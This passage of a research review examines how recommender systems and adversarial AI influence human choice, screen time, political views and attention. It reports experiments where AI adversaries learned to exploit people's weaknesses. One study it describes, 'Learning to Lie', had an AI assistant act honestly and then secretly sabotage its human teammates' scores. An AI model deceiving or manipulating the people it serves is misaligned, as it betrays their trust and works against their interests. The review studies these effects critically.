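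The adversary in that game had a small effect on mistakes, adding about two in 350 attempts, but it had no information about the individual player and could not change the number of rare shapes. It mostly moved these shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The profit-seeking investment partner repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round.

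These results support the premise that records of behaviour reveal people's weaknesses. The adversary had no built-in rule that people stop checking an option that has disappointed them. It learned this from records of people who had not been playing against an adversary. The equal-earnings version also supports the premise about objectives, since the same technique made people better partners when the researchers set equal earnings as its goal.

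### How much the learning adds

The game with the squares came from a contest announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Researchers competed to bias people's choices under the same rule of 25 rewards per square, and the contest tested their entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem won one part of it, and their paper *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) describes a rule they wrote by hand. They thought people like regularity, so their rule rewarded the target in a pattern that slowly stretched, such as every second choice and then every third. The pattern stopped if the player tried the other side and resumed only when the player came back. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate Dezfouli's adversary had achieved.

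The organisers gave more credit to mathematical models. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded that designing rewards from such models was the most successful approach. The disagreement probably arises because the contest had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and schedules that responded to the player, and the handwritten rule was in the second track. Either way, three researchers working from a hunch did as well as a system trained on hundreds of people's records. The squares game therefore shows that people are easy to steer under these conditions, but not that machine learning is the reason.

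A different experiment offers some support for learning from data. *Learning to Lie* (2025) gave teams of people an AI assistant that behaved honestly for ten rounds and then tried to lower their scores for fifteen. The assistant planned its attack with a model learned from data for 13 teams and with a model based on a psychological theory of trust for 12. In both groups, scores fell below the level predicted from the first ten rounds, but the fall was clearly greater than chance only with the learned model. With so few teams, this result is suggestive at best.

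The main advantage of learning may be its generality. Shani-Narkiss and his co-authors needed an insight about this particular game, and their rule would be useless for arranging shapes or playing an investment partner. Dezfouli and colleagues used one method for all three tasks. Their method also tailored each adversary to the kind of player it was trained on. An adversary trained on human records got a standard learning algorithm to pick the target only 55% of the time, and one trained on the algorithm did little better against a model of people. A general method is more useful than a clever rule to an engineer who wants to raise watch time among a billion users with different habits.

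In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues extended this work by replacing the model of the player with one small enough to inspect. The fitted model normally drifts slightly away from an option that repeatedly goes unrewarded. Under the adversary's schedule, it came to lean towards the option even without a reward. They also found that 36% of people resisted, and that people's earlier behaviour partly predicted who would. They propose auditing a service by fitting the same kind of model to its logs and looking for users whose behaviour has moved outside the normal range. An auditor would need those logs, which companies seldom share.

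### Images that fool people in a hurry

Researchers had earlier tested whether people fall for the tricks that fool machines. Small changes to a picture of a panda can make a computer mistake it for something else by exploiting how the computer processes images. Engineers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to ten vision programs that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then made pictures that fooled all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about a sixteenth of a second each.

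People had to say, for example, whether they had seen a cat or a dog. Of the 35 people shown pictures of pets, 29 were less accurate when the pictures had been altered. The alterations reduced accuracy more than the same alterations turned upside down, so they weren't only making the pictures harder to see. In another test, where neither answer was right (such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane), the alterations still pushed people towards the answer the researchers had picked.

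When people could look as long as they liked, the effect generally vanished. A follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, confirmed that such changes can sway people but found that they affect machines far more. This research is useful here mainly because it shows that viewing time matters. That fits Lerman's point that quick reactions are easier to predict than considered ones, and feeds collect many quick reactions. But someone scrolling through videos can look again, and nobody has shown that feeds exploit similar flaws in vision.

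### What a closed game leaves out

Players in these games could earn the money only by playing, whereas someone scrolling a feed can put the phone down, and will if the service becomes irritating enough. The players also had no reason to care which square they chose. Getting someone to choose the left-hand square 70 times out of 100 is very different from getting a committed socialist to vote conservative or a tired parent to stay up until two.

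The stakes were also tiny. In the contest, people under the handwritten rule who divided their choices fairly evenly earned about 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for the others. A loss of three or four cents gives people little reason to work out what is happening. Each person also faced the adversary for only one short session, so the experiments can't show whether people would have caught on over repeated sessions.

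Effects on choice can be much smaller outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' rule moved choices by 1.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). They cite a review of "nudges", small changes to how real choices are presented, in which the estimated average effect was about thirty times smaller, at 0.04 standard deviations, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. Most nudges don't adapt to the individual, so the review doesn't tell us how large a feed's effect can be, but it is a reason not to assume that the 70% figure applies to everyday use of a feed.

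The games may also understate what a feed can do. The adversary had only smiley faces and shapes to work with, whereas a feed can draw on millions of videos. The adversary also relied on a model fitted to other people in another setting, while a feed learns continually from its actual users. It did worse against real players than against the model, which chose the target 76% of the time. Only experiments on real services can show the net effect of these differences.

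### Taking the ranking away

Researchers came closest to switching off a feed's learning during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The apps kept their infinite scroll and notifications, so the experiment measured the effect of how the feed chose and ordered posts.

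In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar test without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of turning ranking on as well as off. They had to rely on users' reports of their own use and have no figures in minutes.

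In a third experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) gave people a browser extension that reordered, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers for six months around the 2024 election. Four of the extension's five versions were designed to reduce political hostility, for instance by moving up posts that showed curiosity or compassion. The fifth added news from reliable outlets to increase people's knowledge of the news.

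| Change | Users | Length | Use of the service | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, ranked to chronological | 23,391 | 3 months | About 21% less time | No significant change |
| Instagram, ranked to chronological | 21,373 | 3 months | About 11% less time | No significant change |
| X, chronological to ranked | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
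| X, ranked to chronological | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Engagement down 0.06, within the margin of error | No significant change |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, five new rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Per day: Facebook −22 seconds, Reddit −12, X +19 | Hostility between parties down 0.03 standard deviations |

The percentages for Facebook and Instagram compare each group with the average American user. On Facebook, people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time than that average and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the second group spent about a fifth less time than the first. This difference is far larger than the fractions of a percent in companies' routine tests. But the chronological group still spent nearly four-fifths as much time on Facebook as the ranked group, so most of what kept these people there over the three months was something other than the order of the posts.

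A chronological feed is a rough substitute for a feed with no learning, so the comparison could overstate or understate the effect of learning. Chronological order gives the most space to whoever posts most often, and a simple filter for repetitive accounts might have recovered some of the lost time without learning anything about the user. But people were still writing posts for ranked feeds, and many participants had chosen whom to follow with the aid of years of recommendations. Facebook also showed fewer videos from strangers in 2020 than it does now, so there was less material to rank.

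### Why turning a feed off may not undo it

In the experiment on X, people who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Had they gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it. People who switched the ranking off kept following the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain why turning the ranking on can change people's views but turning it off doesn't change them back.

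It also means that the result from Facebook and Instagram is weaker evidence against political influence than it first appeared. If a ranked feed had already influenced people's politics by 2020, removing it for three months would show no effect. Joshua Tucker, who worked on that study, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that two years might have produced a different answer from three months, and that people were getting a great deal of election news elsewhere at the time.

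The change on X was modest: a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. It showed up in opinions on current events, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, and mostly among Republicans and independents. Party loyalties and feelings towards the other side did not change. The groups who began with each feed also differed, because people had to choose the chronological one deliberately. Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured personality differences could explain part of the asymmetry.

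X's ranking moved opinion in one direction because of what it showed people. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11% of the ranked feed and 27% of the chronological one. The experiment can't show whether anyone at X intended this. Other researchers found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so the slant may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. The feed on at least one service now appears to have a political effect, contrary to what sceptics claim, though Harris's claim that feeds control what people think remains far from proven.

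The rankings that Stray and colleagues built suggest that X's feed falls some way short of the unbeatable chess player in Harris's testimony. If X's engineers had already found the selection and order of posts that held people longest, any outsider's change should have reduced the time people spent there. Instead, desktop use of X rose by 19 seconds a day. On Facebook and Reddit it fell, but by less than half a minute. These figures don't measure the effect of a complete redesign, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and started from the top 30 to 50 posts that each service had selected, though three of the versions added posts from elsewhere. People weren't obviously happier with the new rankings, since reports of good experiences fell slightly.

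### TikTok and YouTube

A chronological feed makes sense on Facebook, where people follow friends. TikTok's main feed consists largely of videos from strangers, so removing the recommender would leave little of the product. The recommender could therefore have a much larger effect on time spent than it does on Facebook, but researchers have mostly studied how TikTok's feed adapts.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used test accounts that each searched for one topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Of the 200, one account got 89 videos on cooking, another got 89 on sports betting and a third got 76 on fitness. The feed adapted quickly to so little history, but more than half of each account's videos were still about something else, though the account had shown no other interest. Some of those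 may have been attempts to find a second interest, which a real person would probably have had.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated several earlier audits and often failed to get the same results. For example, it found that watching a whole video affected the feed more than watching three-quarters of it, whereas earlier studies had found little difference. TikTok may have changed since those studies, and findings about its feed go out of date quickly. Test accounts also can't get hooked, so they can't show how much more time people spend on TikTok because of personalisation.

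*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) studied TikTok users as they browsed their own feeds on a laptop in two sessions. In one session, software secretly hid a small, random share of the recommended videos. This changed the personalised feed too little, within a half-hour study, to measure the effect of personalisation. Since 2023, EU law has required the largest services to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, so a proper test of that effect on TikTok would now be much easier to run than Guess and colleagues' was.

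The best evidence on YouTube concerns opinions. Liu and colleagues (2025), whom Stray and colleagues cite, built a video site that looked like YouTube and filled its recommendations with either balanced or one-sided political videos. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the one-sided recommendations had little effect on people's views on policy. Each session was short, and Liu and colleagues caution that years of exposure could have a different effect.

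### Personalisation, interface or more to watch

If ranking does add about a quarter to the time people spend on Facebook, equivalent to the 21% drop when it is removed, some of that gain requires no knowledge of the individual. On X, a typical post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Showing everyone the most popular posts would produce part of the gain, much as a newspaper attracts readers by putting its best story on the front page.

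*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which Spotify recommended podcasts to some users based on their listening history and gave others the podcasts most popular with people of their age and sex. Personal recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29%. This is strong evidence that personalisation works better than a sensible alternative, although podcasts were new to many of these users, and a small habit is easier to increase by that proportion than a large one.

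New content can matter as much as better ranking. The 48% extra time that Reels added to Instagram is larger than the difference between ranked and chronological feeds. But the effects of content and ranking are hard to separate here, because Reels introduced a huge supply of strangers' videos, a full-screen player and a recommender together. The recommender needed that supply to choose from, and few people would have found videos they liked without it.

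The interface is the least measured of the three. Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had a small group of Netflix viewers turn off autoplay and found that they watched for less time, which shows that a feature can increase viewing even when the selection of programmes stays the same. The chronological-feed experiments left such features in place, and these may account for some of the four-fifths of Facebook time that remained. Friends, habit and boredom presumably account for much of it too. A ban on ranking is therefore unlikely to achieve most of the reduction in use that some critics want.

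### Whether the gains are levelling off

The asymmetry argument depends on the systems continuing to improve, and the companies report that they do. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in April 2025 that better recommendations had raised time spent by 7% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram over six months. In July he reported gains of 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in a single quarter, and in October another 5% on Facebook. These are Meta's own figures, which it chose to present to investors, and Zuckerberg did not describe the tests behind them.

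They are compatible with the much smaller gains in the technical papers, because small improvements compound and a company of Meta's size can make dozens a quarter. But adding up test results tends to exaggerate the total. Engineers keep the versions that did best, and some of those did well partly by luck. A gain can also fade once the novelty wears off or a rival copies it. If Facebook really increased time spent by 5% every quarter, a person who now spends an hour a day there would spend more than two hours within four years, even with Instagram and TikTok competing for the same time.

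Research on the models themselves points to steady progress at a rising price. Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, reported that the quality of Meta's recommenders improved with computing power according to a power law, the same kind of pattern that had encouraged companies to build ever larger language models. In a simple version,

error = a × C^(−b),

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.1, an invented value, ten times the computing power would reduce the error from 1 to 0.79, and another ten times would reduce it to 0.63. The model never stops improving, but the second step gains less than the first and costs ten times as much. Those are diminishing returns, without any sign of a ceiling.

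Lower prediction error doesn't necessarily increase the time people spend. A model can get better at telling which of two good videos a person would prefer without that person watching longer. In a shop, it can have large effects on sales and almost none on visits, as happened in the *OneTrans-V2* test. A day also has only 24 hours, so time spent must level off even if accuracy keeps improving. A company could find out how close that point is by keeping a small group of users on the same ranking model for several years and comparing them with everyone else.

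## Whether people use these services more than they want to

Removing the ranking cut people's time on Facebook by about a fifth, but that doesn't show whether they were glad to spend less time there. They may have lost something they enjoyed. A better test is to let people decide in advance how much they will use a service and see whether they choose less than they would otherwise use.

### Paying people to use less, and letting them set limits

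Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran such a test in 2020 and reported it in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They assigned two treatments randomly and independently, so some people got both and some got neither.

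In one treatment, people earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They used these apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39%. The payments alone could explain that fall, but people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while had made people want them less, as happens when a habit weakens.

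The other treatment let people set a daily time limit on each app, starting the next day. Once they reached the limit, the app closed, and in most cases they could not override it immediately. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who expect to stop when they mean to have no reason to pay for a tool that stops them, so this is strong evidence that people have a self-control problem and recognise it.

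People in the control group repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps over the next three weeks, but only by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. The two-selves model assumes that users know how their visits usually turn out, and that assumption looks nearly right for these people.

### How 22 minutes becomes 31%

The best-known figure from this research is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, which is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced. The difference comes from habit, because giving in today makes a person want more tomorrow. Permanently removing the self-control problem should therefore reduce use by 22 minutes a day at first and by more as the habit fades.

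A simplified version of the economists' model shows how the payment results supply the missing part. Each period lasts three weeks, and

use = a + b × habit,

next period's habit = r × (habit + use).

While the payments lasted, use was 56 minutes lower, which lowers the next period's use by 56 × b × r. The observed figure was 19 minutes, so b × r is about 0.34. The 12-minute gap one period later then implies that r is about 0.29 and b about 1.16. If a person's use falls by one minute permanently, their habit eventually falls by r/(1 − r), or 0.41, and this lowers their use by another 0.48 minutes. That fall weakens the habit further, and so on. The total is

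22 ÷ (1 − 0.48) ≈ 42 minutes.

The full model, which also allows for how far people think ahead, gives 48.

Allcott and colleagues projected the 31% from the measured 16%. They assume that the limits removed the whole self-control problem, that habits fade at a steady rate, and that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else's. The first assumption probably makes the estimate too low, since some people set loose limits. If habits amplify the effect in the way they assume, the limits should have reduced use by more and more over the 12 weeks, but the effect shrank slightly. Some people may have lost motivation, as the economists suggest, or the long-run amplification may be smaller than they estimate.

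The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal, which probably led more people to use the limits. But the estimate rises when the economists adjust the sample to resemble the US population. The experiment didn't change anyone's feed, and the six apps included web browsers, so the 31% measures how much people overuse these apps, not how much of that overuse comes from recommender systems.

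People also vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked directly how much they would like to change their phone use, about 42% of people wanted no change and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Harris's guess that most people would want only a quarter of their present screen time therefore looks much too low.

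The brief puts the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Valuation studies put the value of a single large service much higher, at $50 billion to $300 billion a year. If both estimates are roughly right, people overuse these services and still gain from having them.

### Staying because everyone else does

Those valuations measure what a person would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stays, so fear of missing out can inflate them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference this makes in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In 2023 they offered more than 1,000 American college students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They also described a mass deactivation, to be carried out if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up, and asked participants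 what it would be worth to them.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| To leave after the other participants have been asked to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| For all participants to leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user would lose $55 by leaving alone but gain $24 if everyone left, so being left out while others stay must cost about $79. When students who wished the service would disappear explained why they still used it, they most often cited fear of missing out.

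The middle row suggests that an informal pact to leave would be hard to keep. Students wanted $39 to give up their own accounts even if the others left, so each would be tempted to stay after agreeing to go.

The results may not hold for most users. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% for Instagram agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people who agree may like the services less. In the Instagram survey, students thought the mass deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely were keener on it. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the study with map apps to check that students weren't just expressing dislike of technology companies or phones, and found that students valued those apps even when everyone would lose them.

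A survey of 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 supports the same conclusion. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, whom Willison quotes, report that 47% wished TikTok had never been invented and 50% said the same of X. The figure for YouTube was under 20%, although Harris had used YouTube as his main example of a system that overpowers its users. A strong recommender is evidently not enough to make people wish a service had never been invented. The Express Tribune's *Gen Z surprisingly wish TikTok was never invented* (2024) reports that 52% of the same group thought social media had benefited their lives, while 29% thought it had harmed them.

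The trap is a serious problem for the view that people get what they choose, since it means people can choose to use a service without being better off for its existence. But it gives little support to the asymmetry argument, because it could catch a student with perfect self-control or users of a service with no ranking. A time limit wouldn't free them, since they have good reason to stay while their friends do.

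### Whether people want the posts they get

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they would have picked. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed of each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

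| | Ranked feed compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users preferred the ranked tweets overall, but only slightly. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a tweet from the middle of the range to about the 52nd percentile. They liked the political tweets selected by the ranking less than they would have liked the newest political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time with the ranked feed.

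Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's stated preferences can therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without the feed becoming more one-sided.

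They had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

The way people are asked for their preferences also affects how much they like the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline by 48% to 29%, with the rest neutral. Those who entered their preferences manually in a structured format were almost evenly split. People may know what they want from a feed but need help putting it into words, so a weak response to a settings page doesn't show that they are content with their current feed.

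### Which sessions people regret

Two small studies asked people about their sessions soon afterwards. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, took a screenshot of 17 people's phones every five seconds for a week and used a language model to sort 34,313 of the images by activity. Each evening the participants marked the sessions they regretted. They were most likely to regret looking at recommended posts and at comments. When they opened a social media app to message someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time. They regretted these sessions only slightly more than those in which they did what they had intended, so many of the detours were apparently harmless or even welcome.

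Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, collected reports on 1,445 sessions from 21 people, most of them students. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. With both measures in the same model, the effect of length halved again. People may therefore regret a planned hour of videos less than a two-minute check that lasts twenty minutes. Regret was also higher at night and after people had been using a work app.

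This supports Williams's proposal to judge technology by its users' goals, and is evidence against using total screen time to measure harm. But people reported their intentions after the session, and someone who regrets an hour on Instagram may be more likely to remember planning only ten minutes.

Regret over social media use appears milder years later. Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?* (2026) reproduces the psychologist Chris Ferguson's account of a study by Eoin Whelan, who asked 389 people aged 20 to 24 to rate 20 possible regrets about their teenage years. Not sticking up for oneself ranked first, and spending too much time on social media ranked 13th. Those who regretted the time they spent on social media were no less satisfied with their lives.

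A low rank on such a list is good evidence that few people see social media as the biggest mistake of their youth, but weaker evidence that they lost nothing by using it. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people regret their actions more in the short term and their omissions more in the long term. Most of the top regrets in Whelan's study were omissions, such as not learning practical skills. Someone who spent their evenings scrolling might now regret not learning those skills and never think of the scrolling.

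### The dispute over the word "addiction"

In March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about addictive design, researchers still disagreed about whether social media can be addictive, partly because they defined addiction differently. Economists call something addictive if using it now increases later use and people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. The apps in the 2020 experiment met both conditions, which is why Gentzkow, one of its authors, says in SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?* that "digital addiction is real".

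Clinicians require more than unwanted use to diagnose an addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no equivalent for social media. Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?* excerpts a commentary in *Nature* by Dar Meshi, who studies the psychology of technology use. He says a new addictive disorder must cause real harm in a person's life and have an underlying biological process, and the benefits of the label must outweigh harms such as stigma. In 2013 the association decided that internet addiction, which it defined to include social media, did not meet these conditions. Meshi is wary of the label because most of the research, including his own, shows correlations rather than causes, and because researchers disagree about where problematic use begins. But he doesn't rule out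 a diagnosis, and he wants the association to examine the newer evidence.

Estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on whether users judge themselves or are assessed clinically. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who use Instagram. According to Nautilus, 18% felt at least somewhat addicted. Anderson says in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that fewer than 2.5% met the criteria for being at risk on a clinical scale, and that a professional would probably diagnose fewer still. If even 2% of the roughly 254 million Americans who use social media were affected, that would be about five million people.

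Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is a habit, and that calling it an addiction makes it harder to change. Fortune (2026) quotes their finding that people who described their Instagram use as an addiction "felt stuck". The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi also rejects the word for the great majority of users. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), she accepts that it may be right for a small number who can't stop despite serious harm to their lives. She argues that reserving it for them strengthens the case against the companies, because applying it to everyone shifts attention from how the services are designed to diagnosing individuals.

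Bradley Zicherman, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats young people struggling with social media, defends the word "addiction". In Scientific American's *Is social media addictive?*, he compares likes and endless feeds to slot machines, much as Harris did. Jenny Radesky of the American Academy of Pediatrics, interviewed for the same article, treats addiction as the severe end of a broader category of "problematic" use. Zicherman and Nesi may disagree less than they seem to, because a doctor who runs a clinic mostly sees people whose use has seriously damaged their lives, and those patients may well belong to the small group for whom Nesi would accept the word.

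Some defenders of the argument rely on a comparison with drugs. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke has called the smartphone a modern hypodermic needle that delivers dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. In *Can You Really Be Addicted to Social Media*, Satel (2026) objects that dopamine does not reliably produce pleasure. Her objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the time limits, which depends only on what people chose to do.

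### Why the problem can be real without a diagnosis

The threshold for diagnosing an addiction is high because the diagnosis is meant to identify people who may need treatment. A self-control problem can be much milder. Someone who scrolls for half an hour longer than they meant to every night loses about 180 hours a year. If they still sleep enough, keep their job and see their friends, they would not meet the criteria, but they would have good reason to want a time limit.

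The 31% and the 2% can therefore both be roughly right. In the 2020 experiment, 41% of participants reported often or always having at least one of the more severe signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones. A clinical scale looks for several such signs together, and far fewer people have all of them. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended the company in court by saying that social media is not "clinically addictive". That defence therefore doesn't answer the claim that people use it more than they want to. The 31% figure also doesn't mean that a third of users are ill.

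People's wish to use a service less can also help distinguish features that exploit them from features that please them. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if people would reject it in advance but use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would be happy to keep it. Asking people the day before whether they wanted autoplay on would help show which kind of feature it is, without anyone having to settle what counts as an addiction.

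## Whether human attention adapts or wears down

If overuse of these services stays steady, it is a nuisance people can plan around. According to the asymmetry argument, however, overuse will grow because the systems keep improving while human limits stay fixed. Harris adds that attention spans are shrinking. Critics reply that people adapt, as they did when they learned to ignore banner advertisements.

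"Attention is declining" can mean that people have become less able to concentrate, that they switch tasks more often, or that heavy viewers of short video concentrate worse than other people. Any of these could be true without the others. A student who can concentrate through a three-hour exam may still pick up the phone every five minutes at home.

### The eight-second attention span

The best-known statistic on the subject comes from *Attention spans* (2015), a marketing report by Microsoft's Canadian advertising arm. The report put the average human attention span at 12 seconds in 2000 and 8 seconds in 2013, one second less than a goldfish's. *Time*, the *New York Times* and many others repeated the figures, according to the BBC's *Busting the attention span myth*.

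Microsoft surveyed 2,000 Canadians but never tested how long their attention lasted, according to PolicyViz's *The Attention Span Statistic Fallacy*. It took the numbers from the website Statistic Brain, which credited the Associated Press and the US National Library of Medicine, among others. Neither of those two organisations could find the numbers, according to press articles collected in *Is Your Attention Span Shorter Than a Goldfish's?*. A survey in King's College London's *How people focus and live in the modern information environment* found that half the British public still believes the eight-second figure and only a quarter rejects it.

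A person probably doesn't have a single attention span to measure, either. Clare Hall's *Eight seconds and dropping* (2025) summarises an argument by the neuroscientist Barbara Sahakian, who notes that young people with supposedly short attention spans can focus for long periods on games and podcasts. How long they focus depends partly on how much they care about what they are doing.

### Three decades of a concentration test

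Psychologists have used the d2, a pencil-and-paper test of concentration, since 1962. It has lines of the letters *d* and *p* with small dashes above or below them, and people cross out every *d* with exactly two dashes. They get 20 seconds a line, and the test takes about ten minutes. The main score is the number of correct marks minus the number of wrong ones.

Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2023), in *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?*, gathered results from 287 samples (21,291 people) tested between 1990 and 2021. Adults' scores rose slightly, and the year of testing accounted for about 5% of the variation between samples. Children's scores showed no significant trend. The adult gain was no longer significant when the researchers used a method less sensitive to outlying samples or looked only at German-speaking countries. The results are weak evidence that concentration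 has improved, but they count against a large decline.

Children also seemed to be working faster and making more mistakes, which could mean they had become more impulsive, but this pattern did not hold up in the German-speaking samples. The data stop in 2021, only three years after TikTok's worldwide launch, and they come from whichever people researchers happened to recruit. A trend over three decades also reflects everything that changed in that time, so better schooling could have hidden some damage from phones. And people take the test under supervision, with nothing more interesting to do, so it can show that they are still able to concentrate when asked, but not how often they choose to.

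### How often people switch

Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has spent two decades measuring what people do at work. In an interview with Cara Capuano for the university's podcast, she said that people in her first study spent an average of two and a half minutes on a screen before switching, and that the average fell to 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds in recent years. Other researchers have found averages of 44 and 50 seconds.

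These figures are good evidence that office workers now switch screens more often, though part of the fall may come from a change in method. The first study, *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness* (González and Mark, 2004), relied on watching analysts, developers and managers at work, and it counted paper documents as well as screens. Later studies used software that logs every switch, including brief ones that an observer might miss.

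People can also switch screens without losing focus on their work. Someone writing a report may move between a document, a spreadsheet and an email about it. González and Mark found that people spent about 12 minutes on a connected set of tasks before moving to another, several times longer than they spent on any one tool or document.

The decline doesn't closely follow the rise of short video either. Mark's averages stayed between 44 and 50 seconds from 2016 to 2021, while TikTok was growing fastest. She also found that people interrupt themselves as often as something else interrupts them. They may have learned this habit from notifications, or people may always have handled dull work this way, and her data don't show which. Mark rejects the view that algorithms hold people's attention hostage and thinks people can learn to notice the urge to switch before they act on it.

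### Short videos and poor attention

The evidence on short video looks more worrying at first. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) pooled 71 studies of 98,299 people. Heavier users tended to have poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response (−0.41). Based on the first correlation, someone whose use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score at about the 35th percentile for attention.

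Only 14 of the 71 studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed contributed to the results on cognition. Of all 71, 87% were correlational and the rest compared groups, and only about a tenth accounted for people's use of other social media. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Lin and others, in which heavier viewers of short video had poorer sustained attention in a survey, but people showed no significant change after using short video in a long-term experiment.

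*Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under and found much the same associations. All the studies relied on people's reports of their own use rather than records from phones or apps, and definitions of "excessive" ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven. The reviewers used a standard scale to rate the certainty of the evidence, and rated 12 of the studies low and 30 very low.

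Poor attention could also lead to heavy viewing. *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction* describes how people with weak control over their attention might struggle to ignore a notification and then to stop watching once they start. Many studies also measure use with addiction questionnaires. A person who reports being unable to stop watching has already reported poor self-control, so the answers would correlate with a test of inhibitory control even if the videos had no effect on attention.

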